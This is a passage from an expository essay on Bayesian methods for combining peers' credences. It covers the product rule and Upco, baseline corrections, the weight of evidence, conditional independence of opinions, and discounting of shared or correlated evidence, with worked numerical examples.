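A credence of 0.6 in heads therefore means a credence of 0.6 that the coin is biased. Combining two such credences with Upco gives 69% that it is biased, and so 61.5% for heads. (Easwaran and colleagues give 63%, but their inputs come to just under 62%.) You should both become slightly more confident of heads, but however many peers agree with you, you can't go above 67%.

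Upco's error here comes partly from using a wrong baseline again. If both kinds of coin were equally probable at first, the baseline for heads was 7/12, or about 58%. With that baseline, applying the product rule directly to heads gives 61.6%, which is almost exactly right. But if ten people all report 60%, it gives 74%, which is again impossible, while combining their credences about the coin gives 66%. The signals are independent given the kind of coin, but not given the result of the toss. Even if you knew that the coin would land heads, you would not know whether it was biased, so one person's evidence of bias would still lead you to expect similar evidence from the others. The product rule applied to heads leaves out this dependence, so each report adds a little error.

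### Weight of evidence

The same problem arises when people estimate how often something happens. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) considers two people who have each seen about 100 successes in 1,000 trials, with no trials in common. Each gives the next trial a 10% chance of success. Together they have seen about 200 successes in 2,000 trials, so they should stay very close to 10%. Applying Upco to their credences about the next trial gives about 1%.

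Both people have a great deal of evidence about the success rate, but neither knows anything else about the next trial. They could pool their trials by applying Upco to every possible rate, as the two friends with the coin did. To do this, they need to know how much evidence each of them has, which a credence of 10% does not show.

Babic and colleagues call this missing quantity resilience, and other writers call it the weight of evidence. In their model, someone who begins with a uniform prior over the possible rates reasons as if they had already seen one success and one failure. A person who has seen three successes in three trials therefore gives the next trial a 4/5 probability of success, and so does a person who has seen 799 successes in 998 trials. If two people with three successes each meet, they have seen six successes in six trials between them and should move from 80% to 87.5%,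 or 7/8. If two people with 799 successes each meet, they should move from 80% to 80.03%. Upco gives 94% in both cases.

Averaging is therefore a good rule for some claims. When both people have seen many separate trials, Babic and colleagues find that the combined credence is close to an average weighted by the number of trials each has seen. If one person has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses and another has seen 6 in 10, together they have seen 36 in 110, so the combined credence is about 33%, whereas equal weights would give 45%.

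The weight of evidence also affects how confident you can be about the rate. Two people may both estimate it at 50%, but one thinks it is probably between 10% and 90%, and the other thinks it is probably between 43% and 57%. A few more trials should change the first person's estimate much more than the second's.

If you can't find out how much evidence the reports are based on, you may still be able to put bounds on the answer. For two people who each report 10% after equally many trials of the same process, Babic and colleagues' formula gives a range from about 5% to 18%, depending on which trials both of them saw. Upco gives 1%, which is outside that range.

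Sometimes, however, people do have evidence about the particular case. Babic and colleagues describe a company whose heads of marketing, finance and operations each report a 97% chance that it will break even next year. Their evidence comes from different parts of the business and is about this company in this year, so the combined credence should be above 97%. A recession forecast could rest on either kind of evidence, so the right rule depends on what the forecasters looked at. Suppose the usual rate is 15% a year and two forecasters both say 10%. The combined credence should be below 10% if each has found separate signs of strength in this year's economy, but it should stay near 10% if each has only estimated the long-run rate from a different set of countries.

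### Choosing the hypotheses

Upco's answer depends on which partition you apply it to, where a partition is a set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. In the urn case, Upco gives heads 69% if you use heads and tails, 61.5% if you use fair and biased, and 71% if you use all four combinations of coin and result.

One reason is that Upco always treats a uniform distribution as the break-even point. With two possibilities, the default for each is 1/2. If you split the first into two, the three possibilities get 1/3 each, so the total for the first rises to 2/3 merely because you described it in more detail. Dividing by the actual prior removes this effect. The product rule gives 61.5% for heads when applied to the four combinations of coin and result, the same as when you combine your credences about the coin. The rule still gives the wrong answer if you describe the possibilities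 too coarsely, as heads and tails.

If you don't know the prior, Easwaran and colleagues suggest checking which differences the peer's credence is sensitive to. For example, a coin may be fair or biased. Once you know which it is, your peer is just as likely to hold a given opinion if the coin will land heads as if it will land tails. The peer's opinion can therefore be evidence about whether the coin is biased, but it gives you no further evidence about how the coin will land. So you can apply Upco to the possibilities that the coin is fair or biased, then work out your credence in heads from the result. They prove that you lose no information by ignoring the finer possibilities when a peer's opinions depend only on the broader ones in this way.

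They illustrate the test with a hike on which you and the philosopher Hilary Putnam see a tree in the distance. Putnam wrote that he could not tell a beech from an elm. You suspect that he can't tell a fir from a spruce either, but he surely knows a deciduous tree from a conifer.

| Tree | Your credence | Putnam's credence | Upco on all four trees | Upco on deciduous or conifer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
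| Beech | 60% | 30% | 69% | 67% |
| Elm | 10% | 30% | 12% | 11% |
| Fir | 10% | 30% | 12% | 7% |
| Spruce | 20% | 10% | 8% | 15% |

If you apply Upco to all four trees, Putnam persuades you that a fir is more likely than a spruce, although he is only guessing. If you apply it to the two broad groups instead, his opinion raises your credence in a deciduous tree from 70% to 78%. You then scale your credences within each group to match, so a spruce remains twice as probable as a fir. Spreading the change this way is called Jeffrey conditionalization. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) shows that if you use it, Upco is the only standard pooling rule that gives the same result whatever order you consult your peers in.

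You can use the test to decide when to ignore fine distinctions, but it does not determine the right partition for every claim. With a claim such as "the project will fail", you may have to judge whether a peer has information about this project or only about projects of its kind.

### Mulligan's criticism

Mulligan (2019), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that Upco is useless in practice because people's opinions are almost never independent. He describes three professional gamblers with equally good records who each give a horse an 80% chance of winning. The first two judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system. Under Upco, the first gambler should move to 94% after hearing from either of the others. Mulligan finds this plausible if the first hears from the third, but thinks hearing from the second should have no effect,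 because the first already knew what judging by looks would show.

Easwaran and colleagues tentatively suggested using smaller exponents for such peers. If five people's opinions count as only three independent ones, for example, each could get an exponent of 3/5. Mulligan objects that the exponents then have to represent both skill and dependence, and that they give bad results even for skill. If your credence is 0.4 and someone you consider a better judge, with an exponent of 2, reports 0.7, you move to 0.78. Mulligan holds that someone who thought the claim was probably false should not end up more confident of it than the better judge.

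His alternative is a formula from Genest and Schervish:

new credence = your credence + λ × (peer's report − report you expected)

The expected report is the mean of the credences you think the peer might give. λ measures how much the peer can add to what you already know. It is 1 for someone infallible and 0 for someone whose opinions are worthless or duplicate yours. With more peers, you add a term for each. To keep the result between 0 and 1, λ for a single peer can't exceed the smaller of (your credence) / (the expected report) and (1 − your credence) / (1 − the expected report).

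The first gambler expects the second to say 80%, so that report changes nothing. Mulligan supposes that the first gambler expects the third to say only 40%, since 80% is very high for a horse race, and sets λ at 0.3. When the third also says 80%, the first gambler moves to 0.8 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 92%. Unlike an average, the formula can give a credence outside the range of everyone's reports.

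It reduces to a weighted average if you expect the peer to report your own credence, which Mulligan thinks is often sensible. But in the dosage case, that expectation would again make the doctor less confident after the colleague agreed. She should also consider that the colleague might have arrived at a different dosage. If she therefore expected a report of 90% on average, the colleague's report of 96% would raise her credence from 97% to at most 98.8%.

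Mulligan's formula is also hard to apply. He chose λ by judgment, and if he had chosen 0.1 instead of 0.3, the gambler's credence would reach only 84%. The formula treats every percentage point alike, so a rise in the peer's report from 89% to 99% has the same effect as a rise from 50% to 60%. If the peer is calibrated, the first rise reflects much stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds by about 12, while the second multiplies them by 1.5.

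Mulligan is right that the exponent of 2 is a mistake if the better judge is calibrated. But you can be correct to end up above the better judge's credence. If the baseline is 0.2, your credence of 0.4 means you have found evidence for the claim, even though you still think it is probably false. Combining it with the judge's independent report of 0.7 gives 0.86 without any exponents. Mulligan's formula also allows an answer above 0.7 in this case if you expected the judge to report a low enough credence.

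Extreme reports are a problem for Upco whether or not the peers are independent. A peer who reports 99.9% has odds of 999 to 1, and it takes about eight peers who each report 30% to cancel that out. Mulligan (2026), in *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence*, argues that existing rules for compromising with peers go wrong when the peers are sure or almost sure, and that a Bayesian treatment can correct for this. If you suspect a peer is overconfident, you could give them a weight below 1, but you would need some record of their past forecasts to choose the weight.

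On dependence, Easwaran and colleagues largely agree with Mulligan. They regard conditioning on the peer's report as the correct standard and say they have no general method for correlated peers. Mulligan's examples of dependence include jurors who heard the same evidence and weather forecasters who use the same radar data. But people who share evidence can still use the product rule if they include that evidence in the baseline and the rest of what each knows is independent. The two gamblers who judge horses in the same way share nearly everything, so their baseline is about 80%, and the product rule leaves them both there.

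## Testing whether two signals are independent

The product rule requires the two signals to be conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, learning one person's signal doesn't help you predict the other's. Two gamblers who judge horses by their looks plainly don't have independent opinions, but most cases are less clear. You can't decide those cases by how often the two people agree, because they can agree most of the time and still meet this condition.

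### Agreement between accurate sources

Suppose two thermometers hang outside a house. Each is right 90% of the time about whether the temperature is below freezing, and their errors have unrelated causes. On nights when the chance of frost is 50%, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. Seeing one show frost therefore raises the chance that the other does too from 50% to 82%.

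Now suppose you already know whether there is a frost. The second thermometer has a 90% chance of showing frost if there is one and a 10% chance if there isn't, whatever the first one shows. The readings are therefore conditionally independent, and two readings of frost justify a credence of 81/82, or almost 99%.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, credits Richard Jeffrey with the point that only conditional independence matters here. Even slightly reliable sources will fail a test of unconditional independence, because each tends to follow the truth and so they tend to agree.

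According to Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, two people's credences in a claim are independent only if learning one would not change the probability of the other, whether you suppose that the claim is true or that it is false. These probabilities have to be the ones you would assign before hearing either credence, since otherwise you could "predict" both perfectly. The condition can hold on one supposition and fail on the other. For example, two smoke alarms in the same kitchen may be independent when there is a fire but not when there isn't, because burnt toast sets off both.

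### The matching coins

Signals can also be independent in the ordinary sense but not conditionally. Someone tosses two fair coins. You see one, a peer sees the other, and the claim is that they match. Seeing your coin gives you no information about the peer's coin or about whether the two match, so you both stay at 50%. The product rule and averaging both combine these credences into 50%, even though your two observations together determine whether the coins match.

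If you saw heads, the peer must have seen heads if the coins match and tails if they don't. Each signal alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, but together they show whether the coins match. No rule for combining credences can help, because you would both report 50% whatever you had seen. You would need to tell each other which side came up.

In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) describe a more practical case with this structure. An intelligence agency knows that two people will hold a conspiratorial meeting if and only if both leave home at noon. One agent watches each person, and the agents can't communicate. If each person goes out at noon half the time, independently of the other, the baseline credence in a meeting is 25%, and an agent who sees someone leave moves to 50%. If both agents report 50%, the product rule gives 75%. But the two reports together show that both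 people left home, so the meeting is certain.

Dependence can make two reports stronger evidence than the product rule implies. In another of Barnett's examples, two students, Beth and Chad, each answer five in six questions correctly. If they are independent and agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right with probability 25/26, or 96%. If they instead disagree as often as their accuracy permits, they agree on two-thirds of the questions and are right every time they agree. Barnett thinks milder versions of this are realistic, for instance when two people have complementary skills and rarely make mistakes in the same area.

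### A causal test

Conditional probabilities for another person's opinions are hard to estimate, but you may know a good deal about where those opinions came from. Dietrich and Spiekermann use that kind of knowledge to test for independence. They start from Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle: things that don't affect one another are independent once you hold fixed all their common causes. If neither person's opinion influences the other's, and their only common cause is whether the claim is true, the opinions are conditionally independent given the claim.

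You can apply the test by listing everything that influences both opinions and asking whether each item is linked to them in any way other than through the truth of the claim. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, sunny weather makes jurors think better of a defendant. Even if you know the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence of sunny weather, and therefore evidence that the others will vote to acquit too.

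Evidence that both people have seen also fails the test, even if it exists only because the claim is true. Suppose two jurors look at the same fingerprints. If you know the defendant is innocent but learn that one juror is convinced of guilt, the prints probably look incriminating, so the other juror is probably convinced too. The truth affects both jurors' opinions through the prints, but misleading prints can also lead both jurors to the same mistake.

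A common cause can also come before the fact in question. If jurors learn that a defendant bought cyanide, the purchase affects their opinions, but it also made the murder easier to commit. Similarly, the bias of the coin in the urn influenced both people's evidence and the later toss. Claims about the future generally work this way, because an event that hasn't happened yet can't cause anyone's present opinion. Two people forecasting a recession, for example, are both responding to the present economy. Their signals may be close to independent given the outcome if the economy's present state nearly settles whether there will be a recession. If a lot still depends on chance, they won't be, and the error from treating them as independent will grow with the number of forecasters.

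Looking for a common cause would miss the dependence in the matching coins example, because the coins have none. Another check is whether each person has seen a different part of what makes the claim true. If so, their signals may be dependent given the claim even though they are otherwise independent.

Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the causal conditions for this kind of independence are quite special and seldom hold in practice. They also show that shared misleading evidence can limit the accuracy of majority votes, as when a team of doctors all rely on a pregnancy test that gives a false negative. Suppose each person is right with some probability above one half on easy problems, and wrong with that same probability on hard problems, where the evidence misleads. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. If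 80% are easy, the majority of a million voters will be right only about 80% of the time.

You can still use the product rule if you know what the common cause is, because you can put shared evidence into the baseline and correct for a known bias. This is harder when you suspect a common influence but don't know what it was or which way it shifted your credences.

### A checklist

These six questions cover the most common ways for two opinions to be connected.

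1. Have you used the same data? Babic and colleagues discuss two doctors who make a prognosis for a cancer patient, one from clinical evidence and the other from molecular evidence. Their evidence doesn't overlap. If both also took the patient's temperature and blood pressure, part of it does.
2. Have you read or heard the same arguments? A persuasive argument with a hidden flaw can mislead you both.
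3. Did you have the same training, or do you use the same method? Barnett imagines students whose teacher explains some topics clearly and others confusingly. They never copy from each other, but they tend to get the same questions wrong.
4. Do you trust the same third person? You may both have taken your view from someone neither of you has mentioned.
5. Has either of you influenced the other? In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, you have a credence of 80%, and two peers who each began at 60% have already met and moved to 69%. If you treat their new credences as independent, Upco takes you to 95%. Their original credences would have taken you to only 90%.
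6. Why are you hearing from this person and not from someone else?

Selection can mislead you even if everyone's evidence is independent. Suppose ten analysts each run a separate test, which comes out positive 80% of the time if a claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If you pick two analysts at random and both have positive results, the likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, which takes you from 50% to 94%. But suppose a journalist looks through all ten results and quotes two positive ones whenever there are at least two. The journalist will almost always succeed if the claim is true, but will also succeed 62% of the time if it is false. Once you allow for the analysts you didn't hear from, the likelihood ratio is only 1.6, which takes you from 50% to about 62%.

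If you can't answer these questions, you have to decide what to presume. In correspondence with Goldman, the philosopher John Pollock suggested presuming that one expert's opinion is irrelevant to another's unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third expert or group. Goldman seems right about two specialists in one subject, but Pollock's presumption is more reasonable for two strangers who witnessed the same accident from opposite sides of the street.

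### Whether dependent believers add anything

Philosophers who disagree about how to respond to peers, including Elga and Kelly, have agreed that extra opinions should count only so far as they are independent. Goldman gives a Bayesian argument for this. Suppose you know that X believes a claim and then learn that Y believes it too. You should multiply your odds by

Pr(Y believes it, if X does and it is true) / Pr(Y believes it, if X does and it is false)

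If X is a guru and Y is a follower who believes whatever X believes, Y is certain to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change your odds. The odds also stay the same if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Lehrer and Wagner's averaging model, however, gives positive weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess, so every additional follower would move you closer to the guru's opinion.

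Y's belief adds support only if Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may form the belief without relying on X, as a second eyewitness does, or Y may listen to X's reasons, look for objections and find that the objections fail. Suppose that Y, after checking the reasons, accepts 90% of X's true beliefs and 60% of the false ones. Y's agreement then multiplies your odds that the belief is true by 1.5.

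In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. The algebra is valid because equal probabilities cancel, so a successful objection has to show that the probabilities are not equal for people we would ordinarily call dependent.

On one reading of Barnett's report, Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that we don't need a principle that discounts the dependent opinions of peers. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he first checks her work, or at least considers whether she is reliable, his agreement gives you some further reason to accept her answer. If he would have copied anybody, he is irrational and therefore not Beth's peer, so you can dismiss his opinion for that reason alone.

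Barnett answers that this depends on what a peer is. Someone who blindly copies a reliable person is exactly as accurate as that person, so the copier is a peer in accuracy, if not in rationality. Barnett also describes a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Dawn can tell a chick's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell from its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chick is female and the millions say it is male, the two answers are equally likely to be right. The millions count as one opinion because they all use the same method, even if each of them discovered it alone.

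Barnett proposes that one belief is completely dependent on another if, before hearing either, you could have predicted the first from the second with certainty. This also accounts for Lackey's cases. If Chad sometimes corrects Beth's mistakes, you can't be certain that they will agree, so their agreement is some evidence that their answer is right. Suppose that Beth answers five-sixths of yes-or-no questions correctly and that Chad catches half of her mistakes without spoiling any correct answers. When they agree, they are right 91% of the time, compared with 83% for Beth alone. If Chad only considers whether Beth is reliable and then copies her, his favorable opinion of her supports her answer. Once you know his opinion, the copying adds no further support, and you would trust her answer just as much if he had missed the exam.

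But certainty is too strict a test. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes down the opposite. You can't predict his answer with certainty even if you know Beth's, and he is right more often than not, but his answer adds no evidence to hers. Barnett explains this as a mixture of dependence and random noise. It also follows directly from Goldman's ratio, because Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong. So Lackey is right that people who rely on others can add support, and we can use Goldman's ratio to tell when they do.

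The ratio also applies to partial dependence. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five-sixths of the time, and Chad copies half of his answers from Beth and works out the rest independently. If you don't know which ones he copied, their agreement on a yes-or-no question should raise your credence from 50% to 89%, compared with 83% if he copied everything and 96% if he copied nothing.

The same two people may be dependent on one question and independent on another. Barnett imagines that Beth writes her credence beside each answer. If it is 90%, Chad copies both the answer and the credence. If it is lower, he solves the problem himself and has a credence of 80% in his answer. When both are at 90%, you should count their opinions as one, but when both are at 80%, Chad's opinion adds support to Beth's.

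### Independent readings of the same evidence

People who have read the same argument share that evidence, but they may make independent errors in judging whether the argument is good. Barnett considers a case in which Beth thinks of an argument and convinces Chad. How strongly his agreement supports the argument depends on how likely he was to be convinced if it was good, compared with how likely if it was bad. If Beth is so charismatic that she would have convinced him either way, his agreement adds little evidence.

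In an example of Christensen's, friends who can all see a restaurant bill add a 20% tip and split the total equally. One calculates that each person owes $43, and another calculates $45. Easwaran and colleagues argue that we can treat the friends' answers like independent evidence, even though they all work from the same figures, because one friend's arithmetical mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If two friends had both arrived at $43 with 90% confidence, the product rule with a baseline of one half would raise their confidence to 99%.

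The bill logically determines the answer, but each friend's calculation is still a private signal, like the two doctors' signals. The baseline therefore has to be their credence before they did the arithmetic.

Most shared evidence does not settle the question so completely. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two meteorologists with the same data, who are certain that the data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each thinks that 60% is the correct reading and is 75% confident of having read the data correctly. Each therefore has a credence in rain of

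0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55

When they learn that they agree, they should combine their credences about what the data support. Their odds of 3 that 60% is the correct reading multiply to 9, so they become 90% confident of it. Their new credence in rain is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

Applying Upco directly to the credences in rain would give almost 60%. If ten meteorologists all reported 55%, Upco would give 88%, which exceeds the 60% limit, much as happened with the coin from the urn. Ten independent readings of the same data can make you nearly certain of what the data support, but they add no data about the weather.

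You can't tell from a credence alone how confident someone is in their reading of the data. In another version of the case, one meteorologist reports 55% because she is a perfect judge of the data and knows that they support exactly that. The other thinks there is a one-third chance that the data support 55% and a two-thirds chance that they support 40%, so she reports 45%. Both should end up at 55%. To tell these cases apart, you would have to ask each of them what they think the data support and how sure they are.

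You can treat a shared argument in the same way. Suppose an argument would justify a credence of 70% in a claim if it is sound and 40% if it isn't. You initially think it equally likely to be sound or unsound. You and a peer each have a 75% chance of judging it correctly, and you both judge it sound. Based on your judgment alone, your credence in the claim would be 62.5%. If your errors are independent, the peer's agreement makes you 90% confident that the argument is sound and raises your credence in the claim to 67%. But your errors may be correlated, because some flaws are hard for anyone to see. Suppose that if the argument is unsound and you have missed the flaw, the peer has a 60% chance of missing it too, instead of 25%. The peer's agreement then makes you only 79% confident that the argument is sound, and your credence in the claim rises to just 64%.

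## Removing shared evidence from the calculation

When you and a peer have both used the same evidence, multiplying your odds counts that evidence twice. If you can work out what someone would believe from the shared evidence alone, you can remove the extra copy, just as the product rule removes the extra copy of the prior.

### The baseline correction

In log-odds, each report is a sum of three parts:

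your log-odds = prior + shared part + your private part

peer's log-odds = prior + shared part + peer's private part

The shared part is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of the evidence you have both used. Someone who had seen everything would count each part once:

full log-odds = prior + shared part + your private part + peer's private part

Adding the two reports counts the prior and the shared part twice. Together these two parts make up the baseline, so you subtract the baseline once:

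new log-odds = your log-odds + peer's log-odds − baseline log-odds

With *n* people, you add all the reports and subtract the baseline *n* − 1 times.

Suppose you and a colleague are judging whether a painting is a forgery. About 10% of the paintings your gallery is offered are forged. You have both read a laboratory report that is nine times as probable for a forgery as for a genuine work, which raises each of your credences in forgery from 10% to 50%. You then study the brushwork while your colleague traces the previous owners, and each of you finds something mildly reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of 2/3 for forgery over genuineness. You both report 40%.

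The baseline odds are 1, so the new odds are 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, a credence of 31%. If you forgot about the laboratory report and divided by the prior odds of 1/9, you would get odds of 4, a credence of 80%. You would move in the wrong direction, because both reported credences are above the prior but below the baseline. Whether there is synergy, and in which direction, depends on where the reported credences are relative to the baseline.

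Easwaran and colleagues apply this correction to three friends estimating the chance of sun on Saturday in Southern California. They all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time, so a friend who reports 80% gives the others no new evidence. The friends combine their reports by multiplying the three odds and dividing by 16, because the product counts the baseline odds of 4 three times instead of once. If each friend reports 90%, the combined credence is 98%. If each reports 70%, it is 44%, because each friend has separate evidence that lowered their credence from 80%, and the combined credence reflects all of it. Upco, which assumes a baseline of one half, would combine the same 70% reports into 93%.

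If the friends all got their 70% from the same weather forecast, the forecast belongs in the baseline, so both the baseline and the answer are 70%. Changing the baseline by ten percentage points has moved the answer from 44% to 70%. With two people, an error in the baseline log-odds produces an equal and opposite error in the answer's log-odds. With three people, the resulting error is twice as large, and it grows with each additional person.

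Without correction, the rule counts shared evidence once for every person who has used it. If five people start at one half and all read a document with a likelihood ratio of 3, each of them moves to 75%. Multiplying their odds gives 243 to 1, or 99.6%, although they all relied on the same document. But if you have read a document and your peer has a copy but hasn't read it, it is still your private signal, and you should not subtract it.

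The correction assumes that the private parts are independent given both the claim and the shared evidence, but shared evidence can itself make them dependent. Suppose two laboratories test a painting that is equally likely to be forged or genuine. Each test comes out positive for 80% of forgeries and 20% of genuine works, and the errors are unrelated. A newspaper then correctly reports that at least one result was positive. This raises the baseline from 50% to 73%, but it also lets a laboratory with a negative result infer that the other's was positive. If both results are in fact positive, each laboratory has a credence of 80%, and the product rule with the new baseline gives 86%. The right answer is 94%, because there are two independent positive results and the report adds nothing once both are known. The correction can therefore fail when the shared evidence summarizes what each person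 found privately.

### Counting the evidence

If the evidence consists of separate cases, such as patients or loans, you can remove the overlap by counting. Robert Clemen proposed such a model in 1987, and Babic and colleagues developed it further. Each person's evidence is a number of successes and a number of failures, including imaginary ones that represent the prior. Their credence that the next case will be a success is their successes divided by their total. To combine two people's evidence, you add their successes and subtract the ones both counted, then do the same for failures.

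In Babic and colleagues' main example, Ahmed and Beatrice are deciding whether Netflix should hire a developer of new series. Ahmed knows eight of the developer's previous shows, six successes and two failures. Beatrice also knows eight, two successes and six failures. When they compare lists, they find two shows in common, both failures. The counts below include one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to represent the prior.

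| | Ahmed | Beatrice | Counted by both | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 7 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Failures | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Credence that the next show succeeds | 70% | 30% | | 56% |

Averaging gives 50%, which would be right if they had no shows in common. But both failures Ahmed knew about were already on Beatrice's list, so he adds six new successes and no new failures. If the two shared shows had been successes instead, the combined credence would have been 44%.

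This is the baseline correction again, applied to each possible success rate. The prior and the two shared failures give a baseline of one success and three failures, or 25%. Applying the product rule directly to the reports of 70% and 30% with that baseline would give 75%. That is far too high, because the shows are evidence about the developer's success rate and only indirectly about the next show, as with the coin drawn from an urn. Multiplying Ahmed's and Beatrice's credences in each possible rate, and dividing by the baseline credence in that rate, gives exactly the distribution for nine successes and seven failures.

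The counts also show how much the two should change their minds later. If they watch three more of the developer's shows together and all three fail, their credence falls from 56% to 47%. If every count had been twice as large, it would have fallen only to 51%.

Two peers should subtract only what both have counted, not everything they believed before they met. Babic and colleagues imagine two people who are about to guess the color of balls drawn from an urn at a circus. Each has played a similar game at a different circus. One saw six white balls and two blue, and the other saw two white and six blue. They then watch four draws together, two of each color. Their earlier experience is private evidence, so they should count all of it, even if they might call it their "prior". They subtract the prior they had before visiting any circus and the four draws they watched together, which leaves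 11 white and 11 blue.

Babic and colleagues prove that two people who keep track of their shared evidence reach the same result whether they combine their evidence before or after seeing something new together. The order does matter if they average their credences, or if they both update on the new evidence and then multiply their odds without subtracting the extra copies.

### When you don't know the overlap

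People often report a credence without a list of cases, so you may not know what to subtract. Babic and colleagues use their model to work out the lowest and highest answers that any overlap could justify. They assume that the two people have equally many cases behind their credences, counting the imaginary ones. If the lower credence is *p* and the higher is *q*, the combined credence is between

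*q* / (2 − *p*) and (*p* + *q*) / (1 + *q*)

The lower limit applies if all the successes behind the lower credence are also behind the higher one, and no failures are shared. Averaging the two credences then gives too high a result because it counts the shared successes twice. The upper limit applies if all the failures behind the higher credence are shared, and no successes are. For reports of 30% and 70%, the limits are 41% and 59%. Ahmed and Beatrice's 56% is near the top of this range because the only shows they had in common were failures.

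When both people report the same credence, the overlap can at most halve or double the reported odds. Two reports of 50% could justify anything from 33% to 67%, and two reports of 90% anything from 82% to 95%. Babic and colleagues observe that the range is narrowest near 0 and 1, but this is only because the same proportional change in odds is a smaller change in probability there. In log-odds, the range is equally wide everywhere.

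Your credence will usually fall well inside these limits, because reaching them requires every shared case to have the same outcome. Shared cases matter much less if they are typical. For example, two people who have each seen 50 successes in 100 trials should stay at 50% if 20 of the 40 trials they both saw were successes.

The assumption of equal weight is more worrying. Babic and colleagues suggest it as a starting point for someone who has no information about how much evidence is behind each credence. But if one person has seen 3 successes in 10 trials and the other has seen 700 in 1,000, with no overlap, the combined figure is almost 70%, well above the supposed maximum of 59%. The limits also apply only to claims about the next case in a series. For a claim like the forgery, where each person has evidence about the particular painting, two independent reports can multiply the odds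 by much more than 2.

### The effective number of sources

Sometimes you suspect that people's errors are connected, but you don't know what connects them or which way it has pushed them. You can't subtract a shared part that you can't identify. You can, however, treat the group as if it contained fewer people. Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out in 1985 how many independent sources *n* dependent ones are worth:

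effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

In their model, every source estimates the same quantity. Each estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and the same variance for every source. The errors of any two sources have correlation ρ. With *n* sources, the variance of the average estimate is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent, so you divide *n* by that factor to get the equivalent number of independent sources.

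| Number of sources | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many similar sources you add. Each source's error can be split into a part that all the sources share and a part of its own. Averaging over more sources gradually removes their own errors but leaves the shared one. If ρ is 0.5, a hundred sources count for slightly less than two independent ones. Adding one source whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise the total from about two to about three.

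You can use the effective number to combine credences as well:

new log-odds = baseline + effective number × (mean reported log-odds − baseline)

This is exactly right if each person's signal is normally distributed around one value when the claim is true and another when it is false, with the same variance and correlation in both cases. Suppose the baseline is 50% and five people each report 80%. If their signals are independent, the combined credence is 99.9%. If the correlation ρ is 0.3, it is 96%, and adding more such people could never raise it above about 99%. When Easwaran and colleagues give five peers an exponent of 3/5 each, so that they count as three, they in effect assume a ρ of 1/6.

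ρ is the correlation between people's errors, not between their opinions, so if you estimated it from how often accurate people agree, you would discount them too heavily.

The effective number is also a poor substitute for knowing what evidence people share. Suppose you and a peer both report 80%, the prior is 50%, and you guess that ρ is 0.5. Your two reports count as 1.33, which gives 86%. You then discover that you both relied on a document with a likelihood ratio of 8. That document alone raises the baseline to 89%, so each of you must have found private evidence against the claim, and the right answer is 67%. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the effective number is at least 1, so it can shrink the synergy between two equal reports but can't reverse it.

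### Extremizing when forecasters share information

People who combine forecasts often take an average and then extremize it, which means moving it further from some starting point. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019) use the base rate that everyone knows before gathering evidence as the starting point in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days, so they count a 40% forecast of rain as more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though 40% is closer to one half. Many earlier methods start from one half and can therefore move the average the wrong way. If two forecasters with independent evidence both give a 30% chance of rain in Phoenix, those methods lower the figure, but the product rule raises it to 62%.

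An average usually needs extremizing because every report includes the prior. In log-odds, the average of two reports contains the whole prior but only half of each person's private part. Shared evidence is in both reports too, so the average also contains the whole shared part. The correct answer differs from the average by half the sum of the private parts:

correct log-odds − average log-odds = (your private part + peer's private part) / 2

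If the private evidence points away from the prior on balance, you should extremize. If the shared evidence moved both people away from the prior and their private evidence points back, you should move the average back toward the prior. In the forgery case, the prior was 10%, both people reported 40%, and the right answer was 31%.

Lichtendahl and colleagues study a harder version, in which a decision-maker hears from experts who share information that the decision-maker hasn't seen. In one example, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and everyone starts with a uniform prior over default rates. The first expert says 75% and the second says 50%, so the average is 62.5%. If each expert has looked at two past loans and they have none in common, the first must have seen two defaults and the second must have seen one. That makes three defaults in four loans, and Lichtendahl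 and colleagues' formula gives 67%, which is further from the prior of 50% than the average is.

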